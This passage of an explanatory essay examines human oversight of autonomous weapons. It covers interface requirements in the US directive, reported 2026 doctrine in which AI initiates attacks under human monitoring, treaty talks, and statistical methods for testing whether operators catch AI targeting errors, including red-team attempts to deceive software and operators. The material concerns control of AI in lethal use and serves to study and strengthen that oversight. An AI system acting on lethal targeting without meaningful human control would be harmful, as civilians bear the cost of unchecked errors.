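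Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before a force can field them. The officials must verify that tests have shown, among other things, that the interface lets operators exercise appropriate judgement. This review does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, or to supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming objects. The crews of these defensive weapons often have the least time to read a screen. Their displays must still meet the three interface requirements and be tested, but the senior officials do not have to check the results. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for other weapons if there is an urgent military need.

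### American changes in 2026

President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days and required annual reviews afterward. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) dates the memo to 5 June, which puts the deadline at 3 September. Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian article that relays the *Washington Post*, reports that officials were still revising the directive in late September.

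Nguyen and Horowitz point out in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memo also leaves accountability for AI with the military chain of command rather than outside regulators. The people who decide whether a display is good enough will therefore probably belong to the organisation that wants to use the weapon.

A change in targeting doctrine could affect operators more than new wording in the directive. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it. The doctrine describes people as initiating actions now, and envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If the armed forces make this change,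 hesitating over a doubtful label will no longer delay an attack. A display that passed its tests with operators who approve targets would need new tests with operators who monitor actions started by AI.

Congress may add its own rules. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports a panel's approval of such rules, but that approval does not make them law.

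### Treaties and principles

International humanitarian law binds the parties to a conflict whether or not states agree on a new treaty. It requires them to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). These duties include no specific requirements for displays, but operators can only take precautions against dangers they know about.

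States have discussed more specific rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 they accepted guiding principles drawn up by an expert group. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, a German article about the 2021 review conference, mentions two of them: international law takes precedence over all weapon systems, and people must be responsible for the use of these weapons at all times. The principles are not legally binding and do not describe what an operator should see.

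An early draft of the expert group's 2026 text would have affected displays more. Главком's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian article based on the same *Washington Post* report, says that American and Russian delegates got several provisions removed over about 15 hours on the last day of talks in September. Two of these required systems to work "predictably" and "reliably", and another required a person to check targets identified by AI before an attack. The *Post* relied on three people familiar with the closed meetings, and Adevărul reports that the two governments and the UN offered no further comment.

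The requirement for a human check matters most for displays, because a state that must have people check targets must also give them the means to do so. American delegates' objection to "reliably" is strange, since their own department's directive lists reliability among its principles for AI. They may have objected more to an international obligation than to reliability itself.

The review conference in November set no standard for displays. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the experts' two-year mandate is to "develop" an instrument. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) notes that the decision creates no new restrictions by itself.

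The ICRC wants a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest, as A News reported after the conference. Under its 2021 position, a weapon is unpredictable if people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain its effects. For the weapons it would still allow, the ICRC recommends effective supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. These are recommendations to states, and the ICRC does not quantify "sufficiently" or "in time".

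NATO's principles of responsible use, a political commitment the allies adopted in 2021, call for AI applications to be appropriately understandable and transparent. Britain's JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive, binds the ministry and the armed forces. It implements a principle that the relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs. Neither principle defines "appropriately" or gives a way to measure understanding.

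### Must the operator receive an explanation?

The philosopher Nathan Wood has argued in two articles that armed forces should not expect too much from explanations. In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), he argues that explanations mainly help designers and troubleshooters, and could give operators the false impression that an explainable system is unlikely to make mistakes.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes treating operators as "handlers" of AI systems, much like dog handlers. Nobody can see into a dog's mind, but a handler who knows the dog well can usually predict its behavior and sense when something is wrong. Pet owners may trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, even though the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do. Wood concludes that trust depends more on familiarity than on transparency. If an opaque weapon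 works as intended in a wide range of tests and does not attack when targets are unclear, people can reasonably consider it capable, reliable and, though the word is awkward, ethical.

Wood argues that explanations also create problems. They help only people who already trust them, and a misleading explanation can damage trust more than giving no explanation. A system without explanations at least makes clear that the operator must judge some things alone. Wood presents this as a warning about relying on technical solutions, not as an argument against explainable AI.

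People who want explanations are usually more concerned with the operator's judgement than with trust. An operator has to decide whether an attack is lawful. If they cannot tell what the label "military truck" is based on, they can only accept or reject it, and cannot notice when the software has responded to the road rather than the vehicle. A News reports a similar UN concern that AI can make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain, which raises questions about human control and accountability.

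Much of the disagreement is about what the operator has to understand. The ICRC's position concerns the weapon's effects, and Wood also rules out weapons so unpredictable that combatants cannot control their effects. An operator could understand where, when and what a weapon may attack without knowing how the network computed a particular label. Experiments can show whether the operator also needs a reason for each detection. So far, saliency maps have rarely helped people judge difficult images, which is weak support for a rule requiring a map beside every target. If a rule instead required operators to foresee attacks and reject wrong proposals, designers could use any display that achieves this.

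The comparison with dogs has limits that matter for weapons. A handler sees at once when a dog fetches the wrong object, but an operator may never learn what an attack actually hit, and so can grow more familiar with the system without understanding it more accurately. A software update can also change the system overnight, while a dog doesn't change that fast. A dog may show that it is nervous, but the classifier in the earlier example gives a combine harvester a score of 0.94 with no sign of trouble. Wood accepts that the analogy is imperfect and treats it as a starting point.

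Wood's concern about trust also depends on whether the software is right. If a map highlights the road and the operator stops believing the label, the loss of trust is useful. The baggage-screening experiment suggests the opposite danger, that a convincing explanation can make people accept a wrong answer.

### Who is responsible for a mistake

Wood argues that treating people as handlers makes responsibility clear, because the person who decides to "take off the leash" is responsible for what follows. A detailed display could make holding the operator responsible unfair.

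Suppose the screen shows "military truck 57, bus 35", a saliency map, the age of the image and a forecast of the attack. The operator has 14 seconds to decide, and approves a target that turns out to be a bus. The log proves that every warning was on the screen, so an inquiry may conclude that the operator ignored them, even if few people could have read them all in 14 seconds. General Crist used similar reasoning when he criticised the air-warfare adviser on USS Vincennes. The manufacturer, the commander who set the pace and the officials who approved the display could all benefit from a screen that shows everything.

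Test results can help an inquiry divide responsibility more fairly. If trained operators with the same display and the same 14 seconds catch only 20% of such errors, missing one is normal performance, and much of the fault lies with whoever approved those conditions. If they catch 95%, the operator has more to explain. These figures cannot settle anyone's legal guilt, which also depends on what that person knew and intended.

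The US directive partly supports this wider view. It lists faulty human-machine interaction and human error as separate causes of failure, and it makes the armed services responsible for designing the interface and certifying the operators' training. It also requires operators to use weapons with appropriate care, but doesn't explain how to divide responsibility when a careful operator has a poor display.

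### From wording to tasks

A tester can turn the directive's phrases into tasks with results that someone can count:

| Requirement | Task for the operator | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Show who performs which action | Look at a paused screen and say what the system will do next | Share of correct answers, with missed attacks counted separately |
| Transparent feedback on status | Continue working while a sensor fails or the weapon switches targets | Share of changes noticed, and the time taken |
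| Clear procedures for deactivation | Stop an attack on a sudden order | Share stopped before the last moment a command would work |
| Appropriate human judgement | Review proposed targets, some of them wrong | Shares of wrong and correct proposals rejected |

The last task needs the largest trial. The participants should be trained operators from the units that will use the weapon, and some sessions should come at the end of a long shift. The mix of vehicles should match what the force expects where it will use the weapon, which may mean many buses and few military trucks. Proposals should arrive at the expected pace, so that a queue builds up if an operator takes too long.

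The trial must include errors by the software, and testers should take these from its real mistakes. If they swap labels at random, the display might label a motorcycle as a tank, which anyone would notice. A bus that the detector misclassified as a truck is a much harder test, because the features that caused the error may also mislead the operator. Testers should tell operators that the software makes mistakes, but not when one will appear.

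Testers then compare the operators alone, the software alone, and the two together. To find out which parts of the display help, they can remove one part at a time. A display with five parts, such as the score, the age of the data, the second-ranked class, the explanation and the forecast, requires six versions, one complete and five with a single part missing. But each comparison uses only two of the six.

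Testers can also try every combination of the display's parts. Five parts that are each on or off give 2⁵ = 32 versions, and each part is present in half of them. If operators make the same number of decisions with each version, testers can use all the data to compare results with and without each part. They can also see whether two parts work well only together, for instance if the explanation helps only when the second-ranked class is visible. The drawback is having to build 32 working displays.

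Another useful version of the display for testing explanations shows a saliency map from a different image. If operators do just as well with the wrong map, the content of the right one was not helping them.

For each version of the display, testers should report joint accuracy, wrong proposals approved, correct proposals rejected, decision time, workload, and the operators' sensitivity and criterion. They should set the passing marks before the trial begins. Otherwise a supplier can present lower operator stress as a success even if its display is slower and catches no more errors.

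### How many trials are enough

Suppose operators review 300 proposals and approve no wrong target. If the true rate of wrong approvals is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that still gives a clean record 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 3/300 = 1%

Dividing three by the number of trials is a shortcut called the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. By this rule, the error-free record shows, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 1%. A force that reviews 1,000 proposals a day could still make up to ten wrong attacks a day.

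| Trials without an error | Error rate supported at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | Below 9.5% |
| 300 | Below 1% |
| 3,000 | Below 0.1% |
| 30,000 | Below 0.01% |

A single error in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%. If the 300 trials are split among ten kinds of terrain and weather, with 30 trials in each, the limit for snow alone is 9.5%, even with no errors.

The result also depends on which trials the tester counts. If only 15 of the 300 proposals were wrong and operators rejected all 15, the upper limit on the share of wrong proposals they miss is 18%. By counting all 300 proposals, a supplier could correctly advertise "below 1%" from the same trial, but that figure applies only as long as the software makes mistakes as rarely as it did in the test. An official who wants to know whether the human check works needs the 18% figure, because it concerns the operators' ability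 to catch mistakes.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred pictures of the same three trucks amount to far fewer than 300 independent trials, because one blind spot can affect a hundred of them. An enemy will also look for situations that cause errors. The US directive requires tests against adaptive adversaries, so the trial should include a team that tries to deceive both the software and the operator. The team's successes show which errors are possible, but testers can't use them to calculate an error rate for ordinary conditions.

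Comparing two displays usually takes more data than a clean record does. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of wrong proposals that operators catch with each display. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of wrong proposals needed for each display is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

A test needs about 353 software errors per display to detect an improvement from 60% to 70% in the share of errors that operators catch. If the software is wrong 1% of the time, operators have to review 35,300 proposals with each display to encounter that many errors, which takes about 294 hours at 30 seconds per proposal. If the software is wrong 10% of the time, the review takes about 29 hours per display.

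Even these figures are too low if each operator makes several decisions, because decisions by the same person tend to be alike. If each operator uses only one display and sees ten wrong proposals, and the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.1, the number needed grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 670 wrong proposals, or 67 operators, for each display. Testers can reduce this number by having the same operators use both displays in different orders.

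Adding more errors to test sessions saves time, but operators who meet an error every few minutes stay more alert than those who meet one a week. A sensible compromise is to use sessions with many errors to choose between displays, then test the chosen display in long sessions with a realistic error rate. Testers can estimate how often operators will miss errors in service only from the long sessions.

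### What armed forces have published

No published military experiment appears to meet all of these conditions. Richard and colleagues came closest in their choice of participants, mine-hunting operators, and compared displays with and without saliency maps. Gardony and colleagues tested soldiers, but only a few. In Chan's ship experiment and the survey of cadets, the advice was wrong far more often than operators of a fielded weapon would expect, so these experiments may overstate how many errors such operators would catch.

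Armed forces have probably run tests they have not published. The US directive requires evidence about the interface before the senior officials approve a weapon, but does not require the department to release the results. Until the end of 2029, US law requires annual reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These reports could list every approved weapon without showing how many wrong targets operators accepted in tests.

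Outsiders also lack the information to judge whether a test was realistic. The latest public version of American targeting doctrine dates from 2018, according to NDTV. Without the current version, or figures for staffing and pace, outsiders cannot tell whether a test that allowed 30 seconds per target resembled operators' actual work.

Some of this secrecy is justified, because an enemy could use a list of the conditions in which operators miss the software's errors to deceive them. A force could still publish its test design, the number of operators, the number of wrong proposals they saw and the share they caught. It could let reviewers with security clearance examine the rest.
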